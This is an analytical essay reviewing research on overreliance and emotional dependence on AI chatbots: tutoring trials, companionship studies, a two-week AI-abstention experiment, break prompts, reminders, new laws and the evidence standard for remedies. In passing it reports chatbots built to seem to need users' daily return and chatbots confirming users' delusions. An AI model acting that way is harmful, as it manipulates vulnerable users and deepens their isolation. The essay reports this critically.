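### When the plain version is a click away

In the Turkish school, a teacher and another member of staff watched every class that used laptops to keep students off other websites, so the experiment only shows what happens when students can't get the answer elsewhere. At home, students can look for the answer in another browser window, and a tutor can't help them if they don't use it.

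People often choose the easier option. In the second fraction experiment, hints and answers were equally available, but more than twice as many people mainly asked for answers as for hints. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of participants used it against the rules, and the researchers moved to a different recruitment platform.

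But the undergraduates who had an incentive to learn mostly used plain ChatGPT as a tutor without being made to. In Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*, a pupil describes using an ordinary model for speed in topics where he was strong and a tutoring version where he got stuck. This division seems sensible, but it requires people to know where they are weak, and the Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned.

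How many people choose the tutor could matter more than how good it is. If a third of the Turkish students had stayed with GPT Tutor and the rest had switched to GPT Base and done as poorly as its other users, the average loss on the exam would have been about 3.7 points, closer to the 5.4 for GPT Base than the 0.4 for GPT Tutor. To measure this effect, researchers could offer one group both versions and another only the plain one, then compare everyone's unaided scores weeks later, including students who never opened the tutor.

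Developers could also make guiding questions part of a model's normal behaviour, so that users don't have to choose a separate mode. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI says it plans to train this behaviour into its main models once it has learned what works best. That would reach students who never switch the mode on, but the model would have to recognise who is trying to learn. An engineer who needs a working script before a meeting doesn't want guiding questions, and a student with an essay due tomorrow could avoid them by claiming to be a professional.

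## Emotional dependence, reminders and time away

Lonely people can come to rely on a chatbot for company. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius (2022) used the term "emotional dependence" to describe people's continued relationships with Replika, a companion app, despite their describing how it harmed their mental health. Emotional dependence in this sense is a form of overdependence, because it lasts and leaves the user worse off.

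### When closeness becomes dependence

The time someone spends talking to a chatbot doesn't show whether they are dependent on it. Suppose two widowers each talk to one for an hour every evening. One enjoys it and sees his friends at weekends, while the other can't settle without it and has stopped answering the phone. Their usage logs look the same, but only the second man is dependent. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also makes this point and adds that a chatbot can come to matter to people who know it is software.

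Dependence also differs from attachment, which psychologists define strictly. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them, so liking a chatbot is not enough to count as attachment. Addiction means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance before a job interview may meet neither definition.

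Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied these definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. As Dolan reports, they found that people form bonds that matter to them, but the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. This finding concerns what researchers have measured, so it doesn't show that nobody is addicted. The review was not exhaustive, and the team had to recheck their sources because they no longer had the records of their original search. But *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when people lose an AI companion, also finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency as a clinical disorder.

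Some users describe something close to addiction. The Brighter Side's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* covers a study of 334 Reddit entries by people who thought they had a problem. These users reported anxiety when they tried to stop, constant preoccupation, and strain on their work and relationships. One had chest pain when not chatting. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

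There is no agreed diagnosis of emotional dependence on chatbots, so researchers use questionnaires. Some ask how distressed people feel without the chatbot and how much they need it, while others ask about compulsive use and its consequences. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, which was tested on 1,259 people and has 15 items covering emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Of these, only the replacement of human contact comes near the definition of overdependence, since someone can feel close to a chatbot without losing anything.

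Many other scales are adapted from older ones for social media or smartphones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales built around the symptoms of addiction may confuse emotional with functional dependence. For example, an office worker with a deadline and a man who misses his AI girlfriend could both agree that they get anxious when the chatbot is down. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

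The evidence behind the labels is also weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026), Deyu Yan graded 22 empirical studies. He rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six, but he selected and graded the studies alone.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

The best-known experiment on emotional dependence comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

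- Text: ordinary ChatGPT.
- Neutral voice: a spoken version with a professional manner.
- Engaging voice: a spoken version with a more expressive and responsive manner.

They also randomly assigned people to choose their own topics, receive a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or receive an impersonal one (such as how history shaped technology). The three versions and three kinds of topic made nine groups.

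Four questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up slightly less dependent on average than those who typed (the coefficient was −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). People who had personal conversations were slightly less dependent than those who chose their topics freely (−0.06), but also slightly lonelier (+0.03).

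However, the adjustment for time weakens the comparison between voice and text. Users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and text users averaged 4.4. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore keener than most, while a voice user who did the same was typical. If keen users are more prone to dependence, the adjustment would make text look worse even if the voice made no difference.

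The finding that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and saw less of other people (p < 0.0001 for all four). But Fang and colleagues randomised only the version and the topic. People chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for changes during the month. Someone whose partner leaves her in the second week, for example, may feel lonelier and chat more because of the breakup.

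The experiment also can't show whether ChatGPT was good or bad for people on average, because every group used it. Loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more also ended up more emotionally dependent on it (coefficient 0.13). They rated their trust only at the end, so dependence may have increased their trust instead of the other way round.

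Even studies that follow people for longer leave cause and effect uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for people who didn't return, but they couldn't rule out that some users had turned to the app because their friendships were already fading.

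### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can test how chatbot use affects people by having a randomly chosen group stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers asked 306 people to abstain for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to abstain for one day. Giving the control group a similar task was meant to reduce the number of people who dropped out or guessed the study's purpose.

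A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Participants also reported daily on their mood, work and social life.

The table gives the effect of two weeks without AI, compared with one day, in standard deviations measured at the start of the study.

| Outcome | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
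| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the end | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The drop in loneliness was small, about enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 46th percentile. Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, so a longer break might have had a larger effect.

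Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Most (84.4%) used it most often for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the AI had replaced the small exchanges that come with asking for help, such as calling a relative for a recipe. In 7.7% of written answers, people who had abstained said they asked someone they knew questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. A chatbot may therefore reduce people's contact with others even if they feel no attachment to it.

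Zhao and colleagues had planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3, so its estimate of a much smaller effect is imprecise and may well be too high. Participants also knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness. In the two-week group, 85.9% finished, compared with 74.3% of the others, though correcting for this barely changed the results. People who abstained for two weeks also earned $80, while the control group got $5.71. The extra money could have made people feel better, but then their mood should have improved too.

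The persistence of the effect is harder to interpret. Only 442 people answered the later survey. The two-week group reported using less AI than the control group even after the ban ended, which may explain why their loneliness stayed lower. But among those who shared their usage records, the difference in actual use was not significant.

Abstaining from AI is a way to test its effects, but companies can't build total abstention into a chatbot they sell, and Zhao and colleagues themselves think that giving up AI entirely would be neither practical nor desirable. Their experiment gives developers a reason to reduce what the chatbot displaces, but it doesn't show that any measure milder than abstention would do so. To test such a measure, researchers would have to give everyone the same chatbot and add the safeguard for a randomly chosen half.

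The trial also probably missed the most dependent users, who may not have been willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

### Break prompts and session limits

A break prompt appears after a set time and suggests that the user stop for a while. A conversation with a chatbot has no natural end, since the chatbot always replies. The prompt may help by interrupting the conversation and making the user decide whether to continue. A session limit removes that choice by closing the chat after a fixed time or number of messages.

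Prompts are easy to dismiss, and people who chat for hours every day see them most often, so they are the most likely to get used to them. Users can't dismiss a limit as they can a prompt, but they can open another chatbot. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues had to block dozens of addresses. Even with the blocking and the $80 bonus, 18.6% of those who finished the two-week condition had used AI at some point. A limit in one app, with no bonus for obeying it, would presumably be less effective.

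It is also unclear whether limits should be based on minutes of use. In the deactivation trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who had used it for longer each day did not. Zhao and colleagues think AI may have become more embedded in the routines of people who had held accounts for longer. If so, someone who asks a chatbot twenty quick questions a day may be losing more contact with colleagues than someone who spends a long evening with it once a week, but a time limit would affect only the second person.

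Sudden limits may hurt people who are already dependent. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes that the sign of a problem is repeated difficulty adapting when something disrupts a user's bond with an AI. This idea has not yet been tested. If it is right, limits would be hardest on the users they are meant to help, and reducing use gradually might be kinder than cutting it off suddenly.

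Comparing users' dependence before and after such measures can't show whether the measures work. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, people who were unusually dependent after the first week tended to be closer to the average by the end, without any safeguard. A person who started one point above someone else finished only about 0.76 points above, other things being equal. A company that showed break prompts to its most dependent users would therefore probably see their scores fall even if the prompts did nothing. It would need a similar group without prompts for comparison.

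### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Such reminders are meant to correct a false belief. Some people come to think that a chatbot has feelings, and in Fang and colleagues' experiment, participants who believed that ChatGPT shared their emotions were slightly more dependent at the end. The Reddit study's researchers suggest reminders within the chat, according to The Brighter Side, but they didn't test them.

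The main objection to reminding users that a chatbot is not human is that most of them already know. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a reminder may mainly call attention to that fact. One of the Reddit users wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me". This person knew that the chatbot was a robot and was hurt by the comparison with people. A reminder that interrupts such a conversation, perhaps just after the user has confided something painful, could feel like a rejection, and it might even increase dependence if the user then turns to the chatbot for comfort.

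The objection is plausible, but it rests on how such a user might feel and needs testing as much as the reminders do. Reminders could also help some users. Those who feel obliged to look after their chatbot could be relieved of that sense of duty. Others may know they are talking to software but forget this during a long conversation in which the chatbot keeps confirming a delusion. Brief distress may be justified if it prevents a user from cutting off his family or acting on a delusion. Much of the distress might be avoided if the reminder came at the start of a conversation, in neutral words, instead of in reply to a confession.

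Researchers could settle much of this by randomly showing reminders to some users and measuring users' distress and later contact with people. They should report results separately for lonely users and for those who believe the chatbot has feelings, because an average could hide harm to the first group and benefit to the second.

In some products, removing features that encourage dependence would be a more direct remedy than adding reminders. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that seem to need the user to return every day, and others that unlock new abilities the more people use them. If a company programs a chatbot to seem lonely, a notice that it is only software has to undo an impression the company created. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that design may be partly to blame for addictive use.

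### Referral to other people

To reduce dependence, a chatbot can suggest that users call a friend, join a club or see a therapist. It can also give the number of a crisis line when someone mentions suicide, but that referral is for an emergency, and its success depends on whether the person gets help in time.

*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* offers a rationale for referring users to other people. In power-dependence theory, the more alternative sources of company a person has, the less they depend on any one of them. A woman whose only confidant is a chatbot would find it harder to give up than if she also had four close friends. On this theory, a referral reduces dependence only if it leads to an actual alternative, so telling a housebound man to go and see his friends doesn't help.

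Fang and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that suggesting human contact is enough to prevent dependence. The text version of ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages on average and suggested social activities in about 15%. It did both more often than either voice version. Yet people who typed were no less dependent than people who spoke, and were slightly more dependent after the adjustment for time. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the suggestions, because the versions differed in many other ways. The percentages also rely on another language model's counts.

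Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone's use increases, and encourage them more strongly to see other people. But their own results give reason for caution. At high levels of use, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less contact with people than text was. It also failed to offer support more often than the engaging voice. Distance may come across as coldness to someone who needs help. Similarly, more people felt worse after saying goodbye to Kirk and colleagues' coldest model.

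Zhao and colleagues prefer assistants that support contact between people. When a user asks about a document at work, for example, the assistant might mention that a colleague wrote it. This would restore some of the small exchanges that AI seems to displace, though many users would rather just get the answer from the assistant.

### What the law now requires

New York and California now require several of these safeguards. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled. At least every three hours, operators must also remind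 users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Both laws require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 called for a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use. It also called for providers that noticed signs of excessive dependence to remind users that the content came from an AI. Reminders triggered by signs of dependence would be closer to what dependent users need than a timer alone, if companies can recognise those signs reliably.

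Other American states are following. A Virginia commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures that year, 16 of which became law. It cites reports of delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide, especially after long engagement with chatbots, and a survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots. The reports of harm are a good reason to act, but they don't show that a notice every three hours prevents it. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested such a notice.

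The three-hour interval also seems long. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' experiment averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and even within that range, heavier use was associated with more dependence. People use companion apps for longer than they use ChatGPT, but a teenager who chats with a bot for 40 minutes before school, at lunch, after dinner and in bed would spend two hours and 40 minutes a day on it and might never see the reminder. Shorter intervals would reach more people, but people would get used to the reminders faster.

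The American laws set only a maximum interval between reminders, so companies could legally test shorter ones. A company could randomly assign users to get a reminder every hour or every three hours, then compare how lonely the two groups were a month later and how often they saw other people. It would also need to ask about their use of other chatbots, because a user who switched to an app without reminders would appear in its records to have cut back.

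## Whether any method counts as proven

The case that no technical intervention is proven rests on three premises:

1. A proven method reduces harmful reliance without an equal loss of useful reliance.
2. Researchers have replicated its benefit, which lasts under repeated use and holds for real users, realistic error rates and current models.
3. No published method meets all of these conditions.

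If the premises are true, no method is proven. That wouldn't make the methods useless, since some of them probably work.

"Harmful reliance" here covers both overreliance and overdependence, and the gains and losses in the first premise have to be weighed by their consequences.

### Comparison with product safety

One objection is that this standard is stricter than the usual one for product safety. A table saw maker can fit a guard over the blade without first studying carpenters for a year, and hardly anyone would call the guard unproven. It seems odd to require more evidence for a line of text under a chatbot's answer.

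A change to a chatbot's interface only works if people respond to it as the designers expect, and often they don't. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the car's specifications. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments. Seeing the assessments disagree might have alerted them to a mistake, but it didn't change what they did. When the assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had set the system to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. In a real product it might be, and the display might then help, but nobody could know that without testing it.

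Companies needn't always wait for proof that a measure works before adopting it. Adding links to sources is only a small inconvenience to users, so a company can reasonably do it on the current evidence. A measure that delays every answer, or cuts off a lonely person's conversation, could do real harm and needs better evidence before a company imposes it on everyone.

### Proof for one setting

A method should have to meet the conditions only in the setting it is meant for, although the second premise may also seem to require that it work everywhere. A drug can be proven for asthma and for nothing else. In the same way, a tutoring program could be proven for school maths, or a confidence signal for hospital doctors.

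A method proven in one setting isn't automatically proven in another. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, acknowledges this. The experiments on automation bias that it cites come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. No comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they were scanning a patient, so the guidelines have to extrapolate.

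The requirement that a remedy be shown to work with current models is also too strict, because a company may replace a model before anyone can finish a year-long trial of it. A remedy should count as proven if it works with several successive models, or if there is good reason to think its effect doesn't depend on what changes between them.

### How close the best trials come

The most direct objection to the third premise is that the best recent trials already meet much of the standard. For each kind of remedy, the table shows a study that comes comparatively close to meeting it. "No" means the study failed a condition or didn't test it. Some entries are matters of judgement.

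| Remedy and study | Less harmful reliance | Useful reliance kept | Replicated | Lasts | Real users | Realistic errors | Current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Traffic light based on three models (Qazi and colleagues) | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Step-by-step explanations (Spitzer and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
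| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Less warm model (Kirk and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, for a month | Partly | n/a | No |
| Tutor that gives hints (Bastani and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two weeks without AI (Zhao and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | n/a | Yes |

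The last row is included for lack of anything better, because none of the trials described so far tested a break prompt or reminder in the form a product would show.

The tutor comes closest to being proven, because it prevented nearly all the harm that the plain chatbot did to real students' exam results, and most of the related experiments point the same way. The main weakness is that students took the exam in the same session as the practice. A similar trial with a test some months later could come close to proving the method for supervised school maths. The model's age is not a serious weakness, since the problem the tutor addresses also appeared with the much newer GPT-5.

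The traffic light for physicians has a more basic gap, because the trial didn't test it on mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own. If the rating models overlook those, the method doesn't work at all. A remedy that meets most of the conditions therefore still doesn't count as proven if the missing one is essential to how it works.

So the third premise holds for the trials in the table, though only narrowly for the tutor. But it is a claim about a large literature, and one good trial could refute it. Systematic reviews are a useful check because they search more of that literature.

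### What the reviews conclude

In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments on reliance for CHI, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction. The review covered 56 studies, according to the CHI 2026 map's summary under the same title. They argue that this research largely overlooks realistic decision-making, and they examined whether the experiments' tasks were valid for the settings in which people would use AI advice. They also found that people need to engage with advice to rely on it well, but that engagement has drawbacks. This fits the experiments on forcing functions, which required more effort from people and didn't raise their overall scores.

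In a narrower review, two of the same researchers, Raees and Papangelis, found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or online workers, and that in 45% the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI. They counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six with no clear effect. These counts don't strictly measure how well remedies work, because some of the "interventions" with negative effects are circumstances, such as a difficult task. They list forcing functions and second opinions among the positive results, and common kinds of explanation and displays of uncertainty among those with no clear effect. The two reviews share authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

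*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu), a 2024 synthesis from Microsoft, drew on about 50 papers and found several promising results. In one study, a model's criticisms of its own summaries helped people find 50% more mistakes. In another, background facts reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. Highlighting words that a language model had given a low probability more than doubled people's accuracy when they used it to research cars.

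But the same highlighting did not significantly help programmers, who did benefit when the highlights marked code that would probably need editing. Passi and colleagues also warned about every kind of remedy: explanations can increase overreliance, a model's stated confidence doesn't accurately reflect whether it is right, and forcing functions can make people reject good answers. They advised testing each remedy with actual users on the tasks it is meant for. Later experiments have given little reason to change this advice.

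Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are no more encouraging. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence removed this shortfall. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people did better with an AI system that explained itself than with no help, but that the explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit of such systems may be smaller than the reported average. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of language models in medicine that found possible benefits for some tasks, with much uncertainty.

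These meta-analyses combine measures of performance, which can rise because people follow more right answers, even if they follow as many wrong ones as before. Many of the studies also tested systems simpler than a chatbot. The reviews are therefore weak evidence that any particular remedy fails. They do support the third premise, since none of them identifies a method that meets the whole standard.

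One reanalysis gives some grounds for optimism. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to Vaccaro's 74 studies to see whether participants had any chance to learn when to trust the AI. Mostly they hadn't. Only ten studies included conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case. The researchers compared the results using Hedges' g, a standardised difference that is positive when people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone:

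| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The 95% interval for explanations with feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so they may have no benefit. None of the 74 studies randomly varied the feedback, and studies that provide it may differ in other ways. Still, explanations without feedback had a clearly negative result, and nearly all the explanation experiments gave no feedback. Explanations may have looked worse than they are because people never learned which ones to believe. Chatbot users often don't learn this either, so the poor results may accurately reflect ordinary use.

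### Short studies and planted errors

The most common weakness is brief experiments. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study lasted one session, with no practice and a median of 30 questions. Such studies can't show whether a remedy lasts, and there is some evidence that the problem grows with time. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that people were especially prone to overrely on an AI after repeated interactions with it, and that common types of explanation didn't prevent this.

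Experts are also vulnerable to overreliance, which makes the use of paid online participants less of a problem for showing that overreliance exists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. But a remedy that works for online workers may fail for radiologists, who have knowledge to check suggestions against, less time, and patients who bear the consequences.

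In that study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Researchers plant so many errors because it lets them use fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 45%, an experimenter needs about 170 wrong answers in each group. If everyone gets 30 questions and half the advice is wrong, a dozen people per group are enough, although more would be better because one person's answers tend to be similar. If only 1% of the advice is wrong, each group needs about 570 people.

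Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 people for a month, so a study of that size is possible, though expensive. If a model made one error in a thousand answers, an experiment would need about 5,700 people per group, which few university departments could afford. Planting errors is therefore convenient for testing models that still make mistakes fairly often, and nearly necessary for testing very reliable ones. But planting errors can change the result, because a warning that raises scores when half the advice is wrong can lower them when errors are rare.

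### Changing models and different users

New models come out faster than studies of them. Bastani and colleagues ran their school experiment in 2023, and it appeared in a journal two years later. Several experiments published in 2026 used GPT-4o. How much this matters depends on the remedy. A confidence signal has to be retested with each new model, which may be overconfident in different places. A check that makes people reread a document depends mainly on the people, who change more slowly, so results about it should stay valid for longer.

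Differences between users are harder to deal with, because a remedy can help one group and hinder another. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI adviser that sometimes declines to advise, an approach developers might use to avoid giving poor answers. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that advised on every decision, while others had one that they knew would advise on only some. The researchers chose at random which decisions the selective AI gave no advice on, and made sure that all the advice was sound, so the groups differed only in whether their adviser was selective.

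When the AI was selective, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think the AI's silence spared the first group from having to compare each recommendation with their own opinion, while the second group missed help they had wanted. Since the AI gave no bad advice, the experiment can't show whether either group would have resisted mistakes better. An average over all participants would have hidden most of these effects. If results like this are common, researchers need larger trials that report on each group separately, and a method may only ever be proven for some users.

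### Product data and commercial incentives

Companies that run chatbots could carry out the missing trials much more easily than anyone else. They could show a safeguard to a random half of their users for months, using the model people already use and the errors it makes in practice. Outsiders have to recruit volunteers and record their behaviour with a browser extension, as Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. Several measures that Ibrahim and colleagues propose for conversations, such as how much each turn influences the user's later decisions, also require interaction logs.

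Access to conversation logs wouldn't be enough for a useful trial, which would also have to follow up with users or test them. Logs record what someone asked and what the model answered, but seldom whether the answer was right or what the person did next. Anthropic's own study of 1.5 million conversations had this limitation. Lack of access is a major reason nobody outside the companies has run long trials in real products, but it doesn't explain why the companies haven't published any.

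Commercial incentives may partly explain why the evidence is limited. People prefer agreeable models, so a company that makes its chatbot more critical or slower risks losing users, and it has little reason to publish a trial showing that it did. But companies also have a reason to reduce over-trust. Passi and colleagues warn that people who misjudge what a system can do may lose trust in it over time and abandon it. Microsoft published their list of cautions, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have helped to write some of the research on harm to users. It is hard to tell how much evidence commercial incentives have held back, because there is no public record of trials that companies never ran or never published.

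Short studies and frequent planted errors are probably the most important causes. They affect nearly every remedy in the table, and with enough money, researchers could correct much of both problems without anyone's permission. Access to products would matter most for studying very reliable models and emotional dependence, where trials need many people or a long time.

### Better models

A more radical objection is that these measures won't matter for long, because better models will make too few mistakes for overreliance to do much harm. Passi and colleagues quote an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure would be foolish not to follow that AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

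Ibrahim and colleagues give the usual reply, that rare errors are harder to catch. They add that people will still have to oversee these systems for legal and social reasons. This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself show that harm will grow. If a model gets ten answers in a hundred wrong and users accept half of those errors, they accept five. If a better model gets only one in a hundred wrong, they accept at most one, even if they stop checking entirely.

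The improvement could still disappear if people use the model more. If they ask five times as many questions and check nothing, they are back to five accepted errors. They might also move from asking about recipes to asking about medicines, where each error does more damage. Ibrahim and colleagues counted cases of overreliance among 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number of cases had risen as AI spread, while their share of all incidents had not fallen. Better technology hasn't yet made such reports disappear, but we can't tell from them whether people now make more mistakes per question, since more use and more press attention would also produce more reports.

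Underreliance also does more harm when models are better. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people undermine the tools meant to help them, and that the gap between what AI could achieve and what people achieve with it will widen as AI advances. Vaccaro's meta-analysis gives this some support, because combining people with AI tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people. If this is right, making people warier in general will become harmful as models improve, but showing them which answers to doubt will remain useful.

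The objection is weakest against overdependence, which can develop even if a model makes no errors. Better models could make overdependence more likely, because they can do more of people's work and may be better company.

### Social remedies

Some critics argue, with some justification, that technical remedies miss the real causes, such as doctors with too little time, patients who can't get an appointment and people with nobody to talk to. *From model failure to system harm* reports an argument that to oversee an AI, a clinician must not only be present but also have the knowledge to judge it, the time and attention to do so, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to intervene. A red light beside a recommendation does little for a doctor who has two minutes per patient or must justify every departure from the system's advice.

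But this is an argument for changing the working conditions as well as the interface. It doesn't show that social remedies would be enough on their own, and the evidence for social remedies is no better by the same standard. Physicians in Lahore followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training in AI, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. The laws that require reminders every three hours aren't based on a published trial of that interval either.

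The two kinds of remedy may also depend on each other. The Turkish school's tutor prevented harm partly because staff kept students from opening another chatbot, but supervision alone would not have helped the students the school had given the plain version.
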